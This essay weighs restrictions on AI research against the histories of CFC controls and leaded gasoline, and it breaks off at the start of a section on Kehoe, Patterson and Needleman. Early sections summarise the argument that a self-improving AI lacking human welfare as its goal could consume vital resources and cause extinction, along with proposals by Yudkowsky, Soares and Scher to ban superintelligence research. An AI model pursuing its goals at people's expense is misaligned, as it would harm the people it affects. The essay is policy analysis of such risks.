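# Should research on AI designs be restricted? The comparison with CFCs, leaded gasoline and other controlled technologies

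## What it would mean to restrict research on AI designs

Research on artificial intelligence (AI) needs no permit in most of the world. Scientists at companies and universities choose their own problems, and many publish what they find. Some researchers and campaigners want governments to restrict the most dangerous research. A research restriction would stop or supervise the search for new AI methods. A publication restriction would allow the research but block or delay the release of its results.

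The case for such rules starts from the claim that some designs could do catastrophic harm. Yampolskiy and Fox (2014), in *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, argued that a machine as able as a human engineer could design its own successors, which might become far more capable than people. They warned that unless the builders had made human welfare the machine's goal, it would use up resources that people need to live and could cause human extinction as a side effect.

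The second step is that governments have withdrawn harmful technologies almost everywhere, including the lead additive in gasoline and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), refrigerants that damage the ozone layer. If countries could agree on those, they could perhaps agree not to pursue some AI designs.

Opponents reply that banning an AI design has little in common with banning a chemical. CFCs are made in plants with a fixed location, suppliers and customers, whereas an AI design is information that anyone can copy for free, and the computers needed to use it are widely sold and keep getting cheaper.

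### Architecture, algorithm and compute

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are programs that turn an input, such as a passage of text, into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. The output depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. The network's architecture is which parts it has and how they connect. An algorithm is any step-by-step procedure, but in AI the word often covers both the architecture and the training method, in which a computer runs the network on examples, measures the errors and adjusts the parameters to reduce them. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations training takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations).

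A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second performs about 10²¹ FLOP in twelve days, and a thousand such chips perform about 10²⁴. If a model needs 10²⁴ FLOP, its builder must find a thousand chips to train it in that time, and a government that tracks large purchases has a fair chance of noticing. If somebody then discovers a method that produces an equally good model with a thousandth of the compute, one chip is enough. Researchers call this kind of improvement algorithmic progress. It is the main reason why people who already favour controls on chips also ask for controls on research, and the dispute over a ban depends heavily on estimates of how fast algorithmic progress is.

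*Attention Is All You Need*, released in 2017 by Ashish Vaswani and seven colleagues, most of them at Google, is the usual example of a publication that changed the field. It introduced the transformer architecture. Earlier language networks mostly processed a text one word at a time, so each step had to wait for the last. During training, a transformer compares all the words of a passage with one another at once, which suits chips that do thousands of calculations in parallel. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue against building superintelligence (AI substantially more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks) in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, credit this paper with the whole boom in large language models, the technology behind chatbots. In *Why a research ban?*, part of the book's online material, they point out that the transformer made training practical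 on specialised commercial hardware.

One paper probably doesn't deserve so much credit for the transformer. Translation systems already used attention, the design's central comparing operation, and another group might well have arrived at something similar. Still, the eight authors needed no rare material, and a competent reader could rebuild the transformer from their paper.

### Five things a rule can control

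| Target of the rule | What such a rule might require |
|---|---|
| Doing research | A board approves a project on new training methods before it starts |
| Publishing research | An official can delay or forbid a paper |
| Hardware | Sellers of AI chips need a licence, and data centres register what they own |
| Training or releasing a model | A developer passes safety tests before a large training run or a launch |
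| Using a model | Employers may not let a model reject job applicants by itself |

People who argue over whether to "censor" or "regulate" AI often have different kinds of restriction in mind. Censorship ordinarily means restricting publication. Its strictest form is prior restraint, a government order that forbids publication in advance rather than punishing it afterwards. Regulation usually means rules on hardware, training, release and use. A company that must test a model before launch is regulated, but it is still free to publish a full account of how the model works.

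A restriction on AI research differs from censorship because it takes effect before there is anything to publish. But much AI research consists of writing mathematics and code, so banning the work comes close to banning people from writing it down, and some of the objections to censorship also apply.

A rule on one target can also fail because another is uncontrolled. If publication is restricted, the researchers who made a discovery still know it and may take it to a new employer. Rules on release don't stop people from using a design that has already been published. The bans on CFCs and leaded gasoline covered making, selling and using the products, but the formulas stayed in textbooks. This did little harm because a chemist who knows the formula still needs a chemical plant to make the product.

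### One inventor, two chemicals

CFCs and leaded gasoline appear together in these arguments largely because Thomas Midgley Jr. (1889–1944), an American engineer, helped develop both. In December 1921, while working under Charles Kettering at a General Motors laboratory, he found that tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking. Later in the decade, the company's refrigerator division, Frigidaire, wanted a replacement for refrigerants such as ammonia and sulfur dioxide, which were toxic, flammable or both. Midgley and the chemist Albert Henne came up with dichlorodifluoromethane, one of the first CFCs, which was sold as Freon.

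Physicians had known for centuries that lead was a poison, and Midgley himself took a long rest in 1923 to recover from lead poisoning. It was still unclear whether the traces in exhaust fumes did any harm. Nobody at the time knew that CFCs could damage the ozone layer, and the danger became widely known about three decades after Midgley's death. A review before launch might have caught the problem with leaded gasoline, but it is hard to see how it could have caught the one with CFCs.

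### The debate over giving up knowledge

In April 2000, *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy 2000), an essay in the magazine *Wired*, introduced a wide public to the idea of abandoning a line of research because of what the knowledge would make possible. Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, wrote about genetic engineering, nanotechnology (the manipulation of matter atom by atom) and robotics. He worried that all three fields could produce things that copy themselves, which a bomb cannot do. He also argued that small groups could cause a disaster with these technologies because they would need only knowledge, whereas nuclear weapons had required scarce materials and well-guarded information.

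He rejected two ways out. He argued that moving into space would leave most people behind, and the danger might follow those who left. Defensive shields could not be ready in time, and building them would be at least as dangerous as the threat. He concluded that the remaining option was relinquishment, which meant holding back the most dangerous technologies "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

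Joy cited the United States' unilateral decision to stop developing biological weapons as a precedent. He argued that these weapons are very hard to create but easy to copy, so a country that develops them makes it easier for its enemies to get them. The same is true of AI designs, which in this respect are more like biological weapons than refrigerants. But Joy's proposal went further than the precedent, because he wanted to limit knowledge itself, and the United States continued its microbiology research after giving up the weapons.

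He saw that it would be hard to verify that the parties to an agreement were keeping it. Verification gets harder as forbidden work becomes harder to distinguish from legitimate work, and his three fields had no clear border between commercial and military uses. He expected inspections on an unprecedented scale, online as well as in laboratories, with a real loss of privacy. He also wanted scientists to adopt a code like the Hippocratic oath and to report violations even if they suffered for it. He thought time was short, because ideas that have spread cannot be recalled. This last point supports his critics' strongest argument, that if knowledge alone is enough to build a technology and copying that knowledge is free, relinquishment may fail even if nearly everyone observes it.

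Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose forecasts had first alarmed Joy, accepted much of the danger in *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000) and disagreed mainly about how much to give up. He argued that nanotechnology results from a general trend towards smaller components, which many unconnected projects pursue for their own reasons. He said a ban on the whole field would drive the work underground and leave the expertise to the least responsible people. He preferred "fine-grained" relinquishment. For example, nanotechnologists would not build anything that can copy itself in a natural environment, and artificial replicators would have to get their copying instructions from a secure central server.

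His test case was the computer virus. He put the damage from viruses at much less than a tenth of one percent of the benefit of computers and networks. He granted that viruses seldom kill, and he expected a far stronger response to anything that could. That is a fair expectation for harms that arrive in many small incidents, but the response would come too late if the first serious failure were the catastrophe.

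Max More, a philosopher and transhumanist, was harsher. In Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), he called relinquishment both unworkable and unethical. He wrote that six billion people would never agree to it, when states had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are frightening and comparatively easy to detect. He compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that belief in God is the best bet because it requires little and might gain everything. Relinquishment is worthwhile if the reduction in the probability of catastrophe, multiplied by the size of the loss, is greater than the benefits given up. More put the chance of a worldwide ban at practically zero and thought a partial ban would increase the danger by disarming responsible countries. The benefits he thought would be lost included cures for diseases that afflict billions of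 people.

This disagreement is partly about facts, which evidence from past bans bears on, and partly about values. Max More added that he would put the free pursuit of knowledge above mere survival even if relinquishment did improve the odds.

In the extracts in Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*, the MIT computer scientist Michael Dertouzos asked whether cars have been good or bad for society on balance. He argued that if people cannot settle that with decades of hindsight, they cannot pick out in advance which technologies to forgo. Freon supports his argument, but leaded gasoline supports it much less, because lead was known to be poisonous from the start.

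### Review boards

Yampolskiy and Fox proposed judging individual projects rather than the whole fields that Joy and his critics had argued about. Roman Yampolskiy is a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, and Joshua Fox was an associate of the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Their model was the institutional review board, the committee that has vetted university research on human subjects since the 1970s. A panel of AI experts with training in ethics would read and classify each proposal. Narrow AI, such as software for sorting mail or checking spelling, could go ahead. Work that might lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can solve problems of any kind, would face restrictions ranging from supervision and funding limits to a complete ban. The boards would also encourage safety research.

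The transformer shows how hard the sorting would be. Vaswani and his colleagues tested it mainly on translation between English and German or French, and a board in 2017 would very likely have classified it as narrow AI. A board modeled on medical ones would also have limited reach, because medical boards work through universities and hospitals, while companies build the largest AI models. Future of Privacy Forum's *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee* (2019) instead started from the biosafety committee, which oversees laboratory work with hazardous organisms, and added features of the committees for human and animal research. The biosafety committee suits this purpose better because it considers what might escape the laboratory as well as the subjects inside it.

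Readers of the early proposals objected that the burden would fall on researchers who obey, letting others reach the technology first, and that somebody would have to oversee the board. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2013) collected such arguments in *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*, the first broad survey of the subject. They sorted the proposals into action by society, external constraints on an AGI's behaviour, and designs that are safe from within. The first category included both regulation of research and outright relinquishment. One scheme, from the legal scholar Grant Wilson, was a treaty that would include oversight of scientific publications and require states to regulate or suspend a line of research once an expert body found a "reasonable level of concern".

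The survey's list of obstacles remains relevant. Nobody had found a clear line between narrow and general AI. A single country outside the agreement could undo it, and might speed up its own research once its rivals slowed down. AGI would be easier to hide than a nuclear programme, although advanced research tends to need investments large enough for outsiders to notice. Rules would also achieve little if the researchers subject to them did not believe the danger was real. Sotala and Yampolskiy still favoured regulation because they considered an arms race among the worst outcomes, but they admitted that they did not know which form of regulation would work.

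Yudkowsky and Soares want research on AI designs outlawed, and a draft international agreement works out what that could involve. They concede in If Anyone Builds It that no law can stop a scientist from thinking, but they estimate that a ban on publishing new algorithms would deter perhaps 99.9 percent of people and nearly all corporations, and say police and intelligence agencies could deal with the rest. They offer no data for that figure. It also matters who the remaining 0.1 percent are, given that eight people wrote the transformer paper. It is much easier to believe their more modest claim that research would slow down a lot without legal funding, open publication or corporate backing.

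### Six questions for every case

The record of earlier controls can test some of these claims, provided that one asks the same things of each.

1. What did the rule control? A ban on a product is weak evidence that a ban on research or publication would work.
2. What evidence of harm existed when the rule came in? Measured damage and a forecast of damage do not persuade the same people.
3. How many actors had to comply? A few dozen manufacturers are easier to bring to an agreement, and to watch, than everyone with a computer.
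4. Did a substitute exist, that is, another product or method that does the same job without the harm? Companies give up a technology more readily when they can sell its replacement.
5. Could anyone detect a breach? Factories, test explosions and large data centres leave traces that a file on a laptop does not.
6. What happened? A rule can end a technology, delay it, or drive it to another country, and some technologies decline for reasons that have little to do with the rule.

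## CFCs: a worldwide phase-out of a profitable chemical

People who want a worldwide limit on AI often cite the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that ended most production of CFCs. Every country has joined it, CFCs have almost disappeared from new products, and the first governments signed before anyone had established what was thinning the ozone over Antarctica. It is probably the best precedent for global restraint on a profitable technology, but a poor one for restricting research, because the treaty placed no limits on research.

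### How CFCs destroy ozone

CFCs are small molecules of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. They do not burn, they are barely poisonous, and several boil at temperatures that suit a refrigerator. Midgley and Henne developed them for refrigerators, and manufacturers later used them to propel aerosol sprays, blow the bubbles in insulating foam and clean circuit boards.

Almost nothing in the lower atmosphere reacts with CFCs, so they last for decades, and air currents eventually carry them up into the stratosphere. The ozone layer there absorbs much of the Sun's ultraviolet-B radiation, which can cause skin cancer and cataracts. Ultraviolet light at that height is strong enough to knock chlorine atoms off the CFC molecules. A free chlorine atom (Cl) then goes through two reactions, one with ozone (O₃) and one with a single oxygen atom (O):

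Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The result is two molecules of ordinary oxygen and a chlorine atom that can react with ozone again. One chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before another reaction locks it into a stable compound, so a trace gas can do serious damage.

The loss is worst over Antarctica, and NOAA (2026), the US government's ocean and atmosphere agency, explains why. A ring of wind called the polar vortex traps very cold air over the continent, and clouds form in the stratosphere. On the surfaces of the cloud particles, the stable chlorine compounds turn back into forms that sunlight can break apart. When the Sun returns in the southern spring, related reactions remove much of the ozone within weeks, leaving the region of very thin ozone called the "ozone hole".

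### From prediction to treaty

In 1974 Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, predicted in the journal *Nature* that CFCs would release chlorine in the stratosphere and destroy ozone. They based the prediction on laboratory chemistry and had no measurements of ozone loss. The essay *Lessons from Ozone* describes how the industry paid for rival research, hired lobbyists and called the scientists alarmists. Industry representatives told Congress that a ban would eliminate hundreds of thousands of jobs.

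The first bans on CFCs covered spray cans. The US government banned CFCs in nearly all aerosols in 1978, after many Americans had already stopped buying spray cans and when cheap alternatives such as pumps and hydrocarbon propellants existed. Canada, Sweden and Norway passed similar rules. Most other producing countries did not, and other uses of CFCs kept growing, so by the mid-1980s world production was back near its 1974 level.

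Meanwhile the forecasts became less alarming. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1979 that steady emissions would eventually destroy about 16 percent of the ozone layer. By 1984 it had lowered its estimate to between 2 and 4 percent. A reasonable official could then have concluded that Molina and Rowland had exaggerated the danger.

In March 1985 states signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on research and monitoring but did not require them to cut CFCs. Two months later Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station at Halley Bay had fallen by more than a third since the 1960s. No model had predicted anything like it. According to *Lessons from Ozone*, the team at first suspected its own instruments, and NASA's satellites had recorded the same loss for years while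 quality-control software flagged the readings as errors.

The discovery made a treaty urgent but did not settle the cause. Some scientists blamed chlorine from CFCs. Others thought that changing winds were lifting ozone-poor air from below, or that solar activity was producing nitrogen compounds that destroy ozone. In August and September 1987, researchers flew aircraft from southern Chile into the hole and found that ozone dropped sharply where chlorine monoxide (the ClO in the reactions above) rose. They announced this at the end of September, after about two dozen countries had signed the Montreal Protocol on the 16th. Firm evidence of ozone loss over the populated northern latitudes came only in March 1988, from an international panel organised by NASA.

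Supporters of limits on AI can fairly call the 1987 treaty action before proof, but the uncertainty was narrower than it is about superintelligence. Chemists had measured the reactions in the laboratory, and instruments had found both CFCs and chlorine monoxide in the stratosphere. The dispute was over how much ozone would be lost and whether the reactions explained the Antarctic measurements. The treaty also started modestly, requiring rich countries to cut CFCs by half. Member states agreed on a complete phase-out only in 1990, after the evidence had arrived. Still, the thirteen years from prediction to treaty were short compared with the decades governments took to act on lead in gasoline.

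### The treaty's machinery

The Protocol limits each country's production and consumption of CFCs. It defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, and it excludes from production any amount that companies destroy or use up as raw material for other chemicals. Officials can therefore calculate a country's consumption from factory and customs records, without tracking individual users.

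The original schedule froze CFCs at their 1986 level from 1989, then cut them to 80 percent of that level from 1993 and 50 percent from 1998. In 1990 the parties moved to a full phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date for rich countries forward to 1996. The parties meet every year and receive regular reports from scientific and technical panels. They can speed up the schedule for a listed chemical by a decision that binds every member without further ratification. Adding a new chemical takes a formal amendment, which each state must ratify.

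| Chemicals | Rich countries | Developing countries |
|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Phase-out by 1996 | Phase-out by 2010 |
| HCFCs, early substitutes that do less damage to ozone | Phase-out by 2020, with a small allowance for servicing old equipment until 2030 | Phase-out by 2030, with a servicing allowance until 2040 |
| HFCs, later substitutes that spare the ozone layer but warm the climate | Cuts from 2019 | Freeze from 2024 or 2028, cuts later |

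The later dates were a response to a complaint about fairness. China and India were industrialising and wanted refrigeration, and they pointed out that rich countries had caused nearly all the damage. In 1990 the parties also created the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay the extra cost of switching to other chemicals and equipment. According to *Lessons from Ozone*, the fund had paid out more than $4 billion by 2023, and China was among the largest recipients. At a meeting in Kigali in November 2026, the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, reported agreement on $695 million for the fund for 2027 to 2029, slightly more than half of it new money.

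Trade rules addressed the risk that some countries would stay out of the treaty, keep selling CFCs and still benefit from a repaired ozone layer. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members, then stop exporting CFCs to them, and later stop importing products from them that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. When only a few countries had joined, these bans had little effect on outsiders. Once the main producers were members, a country outside the treaty had trouble buying CFCs and lost customers for its appliances.

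### Research stayed legal

When production was about to end in rich countries, the parties exempted small amounts for laboratory and analytical uses. Suppliers may still sell high-purity CFCs in small labelled containers, as reference materials and as solvents for chemical tests. The parties have since withdrawn the exemption for several tests that have good alternatives, and in 2019 they extended the rest of it indefinitely. Atmospheric scientists benefit because they need known quantities of a CFC to calibrate the instruments that measure it in the air.

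Even without this exemption, chemists would not have needed permission to study CFCs or publish better ways to make them. The parties also promised to cooperate on research into substitutes, exchange technical information and help poorer countries obtain the technology. This is the opposite of Joy's relinquishment, because the phase-out depended on more people learning how to do without CFCs. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a limit on large training runs, with no restrictions on small experiments or publication.

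Regulators could safely leave laboratories alone because the damage from CFCs depends on tonnage. At its peak, the industry made about a million tonnes a year, and a few grams in a flask make no difference to the ozone layer. The two sides disagree partly about whether small AI experiments are equally harmless, because an experiment may produce a method that somebody else can use at full scale.

A second exemption, for chemicals that factories use as feedstock (raw material for other products), has caused more trouble. Negotiators allowed it because they expected very little to escape. The original estimate was that 0.5 percent of the amount produced would leak and that production would decline. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) found instead that feedstock use rose by 163 percent between 2000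 and 2024 and that about 3.6 percent escapes, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). At current rates, this could delay the recovery of the ozone layer at middle latitudes by about seven years. An exemption for "harmless" AI work presents the same difficulty, because the exempt activity may grow or prove more harmful than the drafters assumed.

### The CFC-11 breach

CFC-11 was commonly used to make insulating foam. By 2010 countries reported that they had almost entirely stopped producing it. Old foam and refrigerators still leaked the gas, but less each year, so scientists expected its concentration in the air to keep falling at a steady or increasing rate.

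In 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that the decline had slowed by about half after 2012. They could convert this into emissions because the atmosphere removes CFC-11 at a fairly well-known rate. If B is the total mass of the gas in the atmosphere and τ is its average lifetime, about fifty years, then yearly emissions E are roughly

E = (change in B over the year) + B/τ

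The second term is the mass that sunlight destroys in a year. If B falls more slowly than that, somebody must be releasing more gas. Montzka's team calculated that emissions after 2012 were about 13,000 tonnes a year, or roughly a quarter, higher than the average for 2002 to 2012. Leaks from old equipment could not easily explain such a large rise, so the team suspected new, unreported production. A growing difference in concentration between the hemispheres suggested a northern source, and other gases in the same air samples suggested eastern Asia.

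Two monitoring stations, Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, lie downwind of eastern China. Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and an international team used weather models to work out where the air had come from when CFC-11 spiked at these stations. They reported in 2019 that eastern China had emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This increase explained at least 40 to 60 percent of the global rise. No station could locate the source of the rest. Eighteen Chinese foam manufacturers had meanwhile admitted to investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, that they used CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives.

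China stepped up inspections and enforcement. Global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes from 2018 to 2019, to around 52,000 tonnes, close to the average for 2008 to 2012. Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Says Ozone Layer Slowly Healing, Hole to Mend by 2066* later reported that emissions were back to the level scientists expected.

The episode is encouraging about compliance because a large illegal industry shrank within about two years of being exposed. But it had run for about five years before anyone published the evidence, and the treaty's reporting system had missed it because the offenders did not report their production. Scientists detected the production because CFC-11 spreads through the atmosphere, where researchers in other countries can measure it without entering the factory. Outsiders have no comparable way to detect a new training method, so the comparison again favours rules on hardware.

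Even for gases, detection is incomplete. IISD, a research institute that follows environmental negotiations, listed the gap between atmospheric measurements and reported emissions among the most contentious issues at the parties' 37th meeting. A year later, in Kigali, the parties considered a continuing gap for HFC-23, a strong greenhouse gas. According to the Ozone Secretariat, they encouraged countries to share data voluntarily and asked for more analysis, but could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations in regions that lack them.

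### The state of the ozone layer

The Ozone Secretariat puts the reduction in ozone-depleting substances at 99.5 percent so far. The ozone layer is recovering much more slowly because gas already released persists. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme publish a scientific assessment every four years. The 2022 edition projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The panel has issued an executive summary of the newest edition, the *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), and the full report is due at the end of 2026. News coverage in November 2026, such as The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026), reported that researchers expected the Antarctic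 hole to recover in the 2070s.

Chlorine and bromine levels, which have been falling for a quarter of a century, are a better measure of the treaty's effect than the size of the ozone hole in a single year. WMO (2026) ranked the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring, which NOAA attributes to an unusually strong polar vortex. Paul Newman, who has long led NASA's ozone research, said it would have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-depleting substances were still at the peak they reached around the year 2000.

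### What the case can support in the AI debate

In a talk on a possible AI treaty, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher (2025) listed the Montreal Protocol with nuclear, chemical and biological arms control. Scher is a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building superintelligence. He said that measures like those in his proposal had been "done before to some extent", which should make people less inclined to dismiss them as crazy. He did not suggest that an AI treaty would be easy.

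The history supports this much of Scher's argument. Rival governments, including both sides of the Cold War, accepted limits on private industries to reduce a shared danger while much of the science was unsettled. In one respect CFCs are closer to AI than nuclear weapons are, because private companies made CFCs for ordinary customers. But Scher's treaty would also ban AI research, and the Montreal Protocol doesn't support that part of it.

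Critics reply that CFCs were an unusually easy problem. A few dozen companies made them, substitutes were available, and the largest producer, the American company DuPont, stood to profit from the change. The first point is largely right, but it leaves out the thousands of firms that built refrigerators, blew foam or cleaned electronics with CFCs, all of which had to change their products or processes. Governments could leave most of those firms alone because so few plants made the chemical. Scher makes a similar argument about AI chips. He estimates that about three factories in the world produce the essential processors, so inspectors could track what leaves them. New algorithms, by contrast, can come from any competent research group.

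Spray cans had cheap alternatives to CFCs in the 1970s, but refrigerators, air conditioners and many industrial processes had no commercial replacement when states signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987. DuPont worked on substitutes in the 1970s but largely stopped around 1980, when regulation in the United States began to look unlikely. It resumed in 1986, as international limits became plausible. The first commercial plants for HFC-134a, which replaced the main CFC in refrigerators and car air conditioners, opened in 1990. Other users found solutions that nobody had planned for, such as the electronics companies that learned to solder circuit boards in ways that needed no cleaning afterwards. Companies therefore developed many of the substitutes because they expected a ban, and people who say that no alternative to advanced AI exists today could be making the same mistake as the CFC industry.

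That argument has a limit. Customers wanted cold food, and a refrigerant that did not damage the ozone layer kept it just as cold. With AI, as Scher concedes, the ability that makes a system valuable is closely tied to what makes it dangerous. Narrow systems might do much of the useful work, such as designing drugs or translating documents, but a company that wants a machine able to do any job would not consider them equivalent. Replacing CFCs also created a new harm, because the HFCs used instead turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, some of them thousands of times stronger than carbon dioxide. The parties had to bring them under the treaty with the Kigali Amendment of 2016.

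DuPont's conduct partly supports both readings. In 1975 it publicly promised to stop production if reputable evidence showed that CFCs endangered health by depleting ozone. *Lessons from Ozone* suggests that the company never expected anyone to meet its conditions. In 1986 DuPont accepted the idea of international limits, partly because it feared that Congress would otherwise restrict only American producers, but it still resisted a full phase-out. On 4 March 1988, six months after states signed the treaty, its chairman, Richard Heckert, wrote to three US senators that the science did not justify dramatic cuts. The NASA-organised panel reported on 15 March, and nine days later DuPont announced that it would leave the CFC business.

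The company could expect to sell more expensive replacements once the treaty had removed the cheaper product from the market. CFCs also brought in only about 2 percent of its revenue, so it could afford to give them up. Yet it spent more than a decade fighting the rules from which it later profited, and it finally reversed its position within days of new evidence. Commercial interest made the phase-out easier to complete, but it does not explain how the phase-out began. The leading AI developers are in a different position, because more capable AI is their main product and they have no replacement to sell.

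Scher put the CFC market at about $10 billion at the time of the treaty and Nvidia's stock-market value alone at $4 trillion, and he guessed that the AI industry is some thirty times larger than the CFC industry was. The two dollar figures measure different things, since the first is presumably a year's sales and the second reflects profits that investors expect over many years. Nvidia's sales in the fiscal year before his talk were about $130 billion, or thirteen times the CFC figure without adjusting for inflation. That is still a large difference, and expected profits matter too, because companies would lobby to protect them.

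The two bans also differ in how much cheating they can tolerate. The ozone layer kept recovering during the CFC-11 breach because a few thousand extra tonnes a year delay recovery only slightly. Scher holds that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten people everywhere, so one successful violation could defeat the purpose of the treaty. He also thinks countries might be less tempted to cheat on an AI ban. A foam factory that uses illegal CFCs keeps the savings and shares the damage with the whole world, whereas a government that builds an AI it cannot control would, in his view, be among the victims. This would deter only governments that share his view of the danger. A government that expects to stay in control would see a large advantage in being the only one to break the ban.

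## Leaded gasoline: early warnings and a late ban

Governments took far longer to act on lead in gasoline than on CFCs, although scientists warned about it before most drivers had bought any. The first warning reached the US Public Health Service in 1922, the first federal limit meant to protect health followed in 1973, and the last country stopped selling leaded gasoline for cars in 2021. People who want AI developers to show that a system is safe before releasing it can draw much of their argument from the first few years of this history. The phase-out is also evidence that governments can end nearly all drivers' use of a product worldwide while its recipe stays public.

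### Why lead went into gasoline

A piston in a gasoline engine compresses a mixture of fuel and air before a spark lights it. Higher compression gets more work out of each gallon, but it also heats the mixture. If part of the mixture ignites by itself before the flame reaches it, the pressure jumps and the driver hears a metallic knock. Knocking wastes power and can damage the engine. A fuel's octane rating measures how well it resists knock, so fuel with a higher rating lets engineers build engines with higher compression.

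Tetraethyl lead is a lead atom bound to four small hydrocarbon groups, which allow it to dissolve in gasoline. It breaks up in the hot cylinder, and the remaining lead and lead oxide absorb the reactive fragments that would otherwise start the early ignition. A very small amount is enough. The Public Health Service later recommended a ceiling of 3 cubic centimetres per gallon, less than a thousandth of the volume. Most of the lead leaves through the exhaust pipe.

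Ethanol, the alcohol in drinks, also prevents knock. *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, a history by Needleman and Gee for the European Environment Agency, includes the historian Bill Kovarik's account of this alternative. In October 1921, two months before he found that lead worked, Midgley used a fuel blend with 30 percent alcohol to drive to an engineers' meeting, and he praised how cleanly it burned. In tests for the US Navy in 1933, a blend with 20 percent alcohol performed almost exactly like leaded gasoline.

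The companies had a commercial reason to prefer lead to ethanol. Chemists had known tetraethyl lead since the 1850s, so General Motors could not patent the substance, but it could patent its use in fuel and gain a monopoly that ethanol did not offer. In 1924 General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey founded the Ethyl Corporation to sell the additive, and kept the word "lead" out of its name and advertising. DuPont, a large shareholder in General Motors, manufactured the additive.

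Changing Lanes' *Mustard Gas, Dynamite, Leaded Gasoline, and A.I* (2024), an essay that compares AI with older inventions, blames the patent for the rejection of a harmless alternative. That explanation is probably too simple, because lead was cheaper to use as well as more profitable to sell. A refiner needed some 250 times as much alcohol as lead to treat a gallon, and Midgley thought that alcohol from farm waste would cost two dollars a gallon. Still, by April 1925 Midgley and his superior, Kettering, were telling the public that no other material would work, which contradicted Midgley's published research. The US Department of Commerce had meanwhile prepared a report, which it did not release, on the alternatives already in routine use in about two dozen other industrial countries.

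### The deaths of 1924 and the conference of 1925

The 1922 warning came from William Mansfield Clark, a chemist who knew of wartime research on tetraethyl lead as a possible weapon. He expected lead dust to hang in the air over busy streets. The Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, asked the chairman of General Motors whether anyone had considered the effect on public health. Midgley answered that the company had thought about it seriously, "although no actual experimental data has been taken", and that the average street would probably have too little lead to detect. General Motors then paid the federal Bureau of Mines to test exhaust fumes on animals, under terms that let the Ethyl Corporation approve the drafts. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, refused to take part because he thought the work needed unbiased funding.

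In late October 1924 Ernest Oelgert, who worked with the lead additive at Standard Oil's Bayway laboratories in New Jersey, began to hallucinate and ran around the plant in terror. He and four colleagues died within days, and another 35 had severe neurological symptoms. At least six more workers died at DuPont's plant in Deepwater, New Jersey, and at General Motors' research laboratory in Dayton, Ohio. Reporters from *The New York Times* uncovered over 300 poisonings at Deepwater, where workers called the plant "the house of butterflies" because so many of them hallucinated insects.

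Several state and local authorities, including New York's, banned the sale of leaded gasoline. The day after the fifth Bayway death, the Bureau of Mines announced that its animal experiments showed no danger to the public. Medical critics replied that the Bureau had used too few animals for too short a time. The companies rightly argued that factory workers handled the concentrated liquid while the public would breathe only traces, but nobody knew what breathing those traces for years would do.

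Cumming called a conference in Washington in May 1925. The industry's speakers argued that leaded gasoline was essential to American progress, that every innovation carries risks, that careless workers had caused their own deaths, and that nobody had shown any harm to the public. Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official, said that 27 months of public use should have been enough to reveal any poisonings. Few people knew that the Ethyl Corporation was paying him as a consultant. Frank Howard of Ethyl called the additive an "apparent gift of God" and asked whether the country should give it up because some animals had died in experiments.

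Henderson predicted that the poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded gasoline before the public and the government noticed. Alice Hamilton, the country's leading authority on industrial lead poisoning, asked how anyone could control conditions across a whole country when it was hard enough inside a factory. A physician named Touart, who had treated some of the workers, wanted the fuel kept off the market until someone had conclusively shown it was not poisonous. There was hardly any evidence, and he and the industry disagreed mainly about who had to produce it.

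Cumming had intended to give two or three days to discussing alternatives, but the meeting ended after less than seven hours without discussing them. Ethyl suspended sales while a committee of scientists investigated. Over seven months, the committee examined 252 drivers, garage and filling-station attendants, and factory workers. It found "no good grounds" for a ban as long as the government regulated the fuel properly, but warned that its data were incomplete and that longer exposure might cause chronic disease. It urged the Public Health Service to seek public money for further studies.

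Sales resumed in 1926. The Public Health Service never did the follow-up research, and Ethyl avoided formal regulation by voluntarily accepting the recommended ceiling. The seven-month study of working adults could detect acute poisoning but not a slow loss of intelligence in children. The committee acknowledged the limits of its work, and the worse mistake was letting its provisional conclusion stand for forty years.

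### Kehoe, Patterson and Needleman

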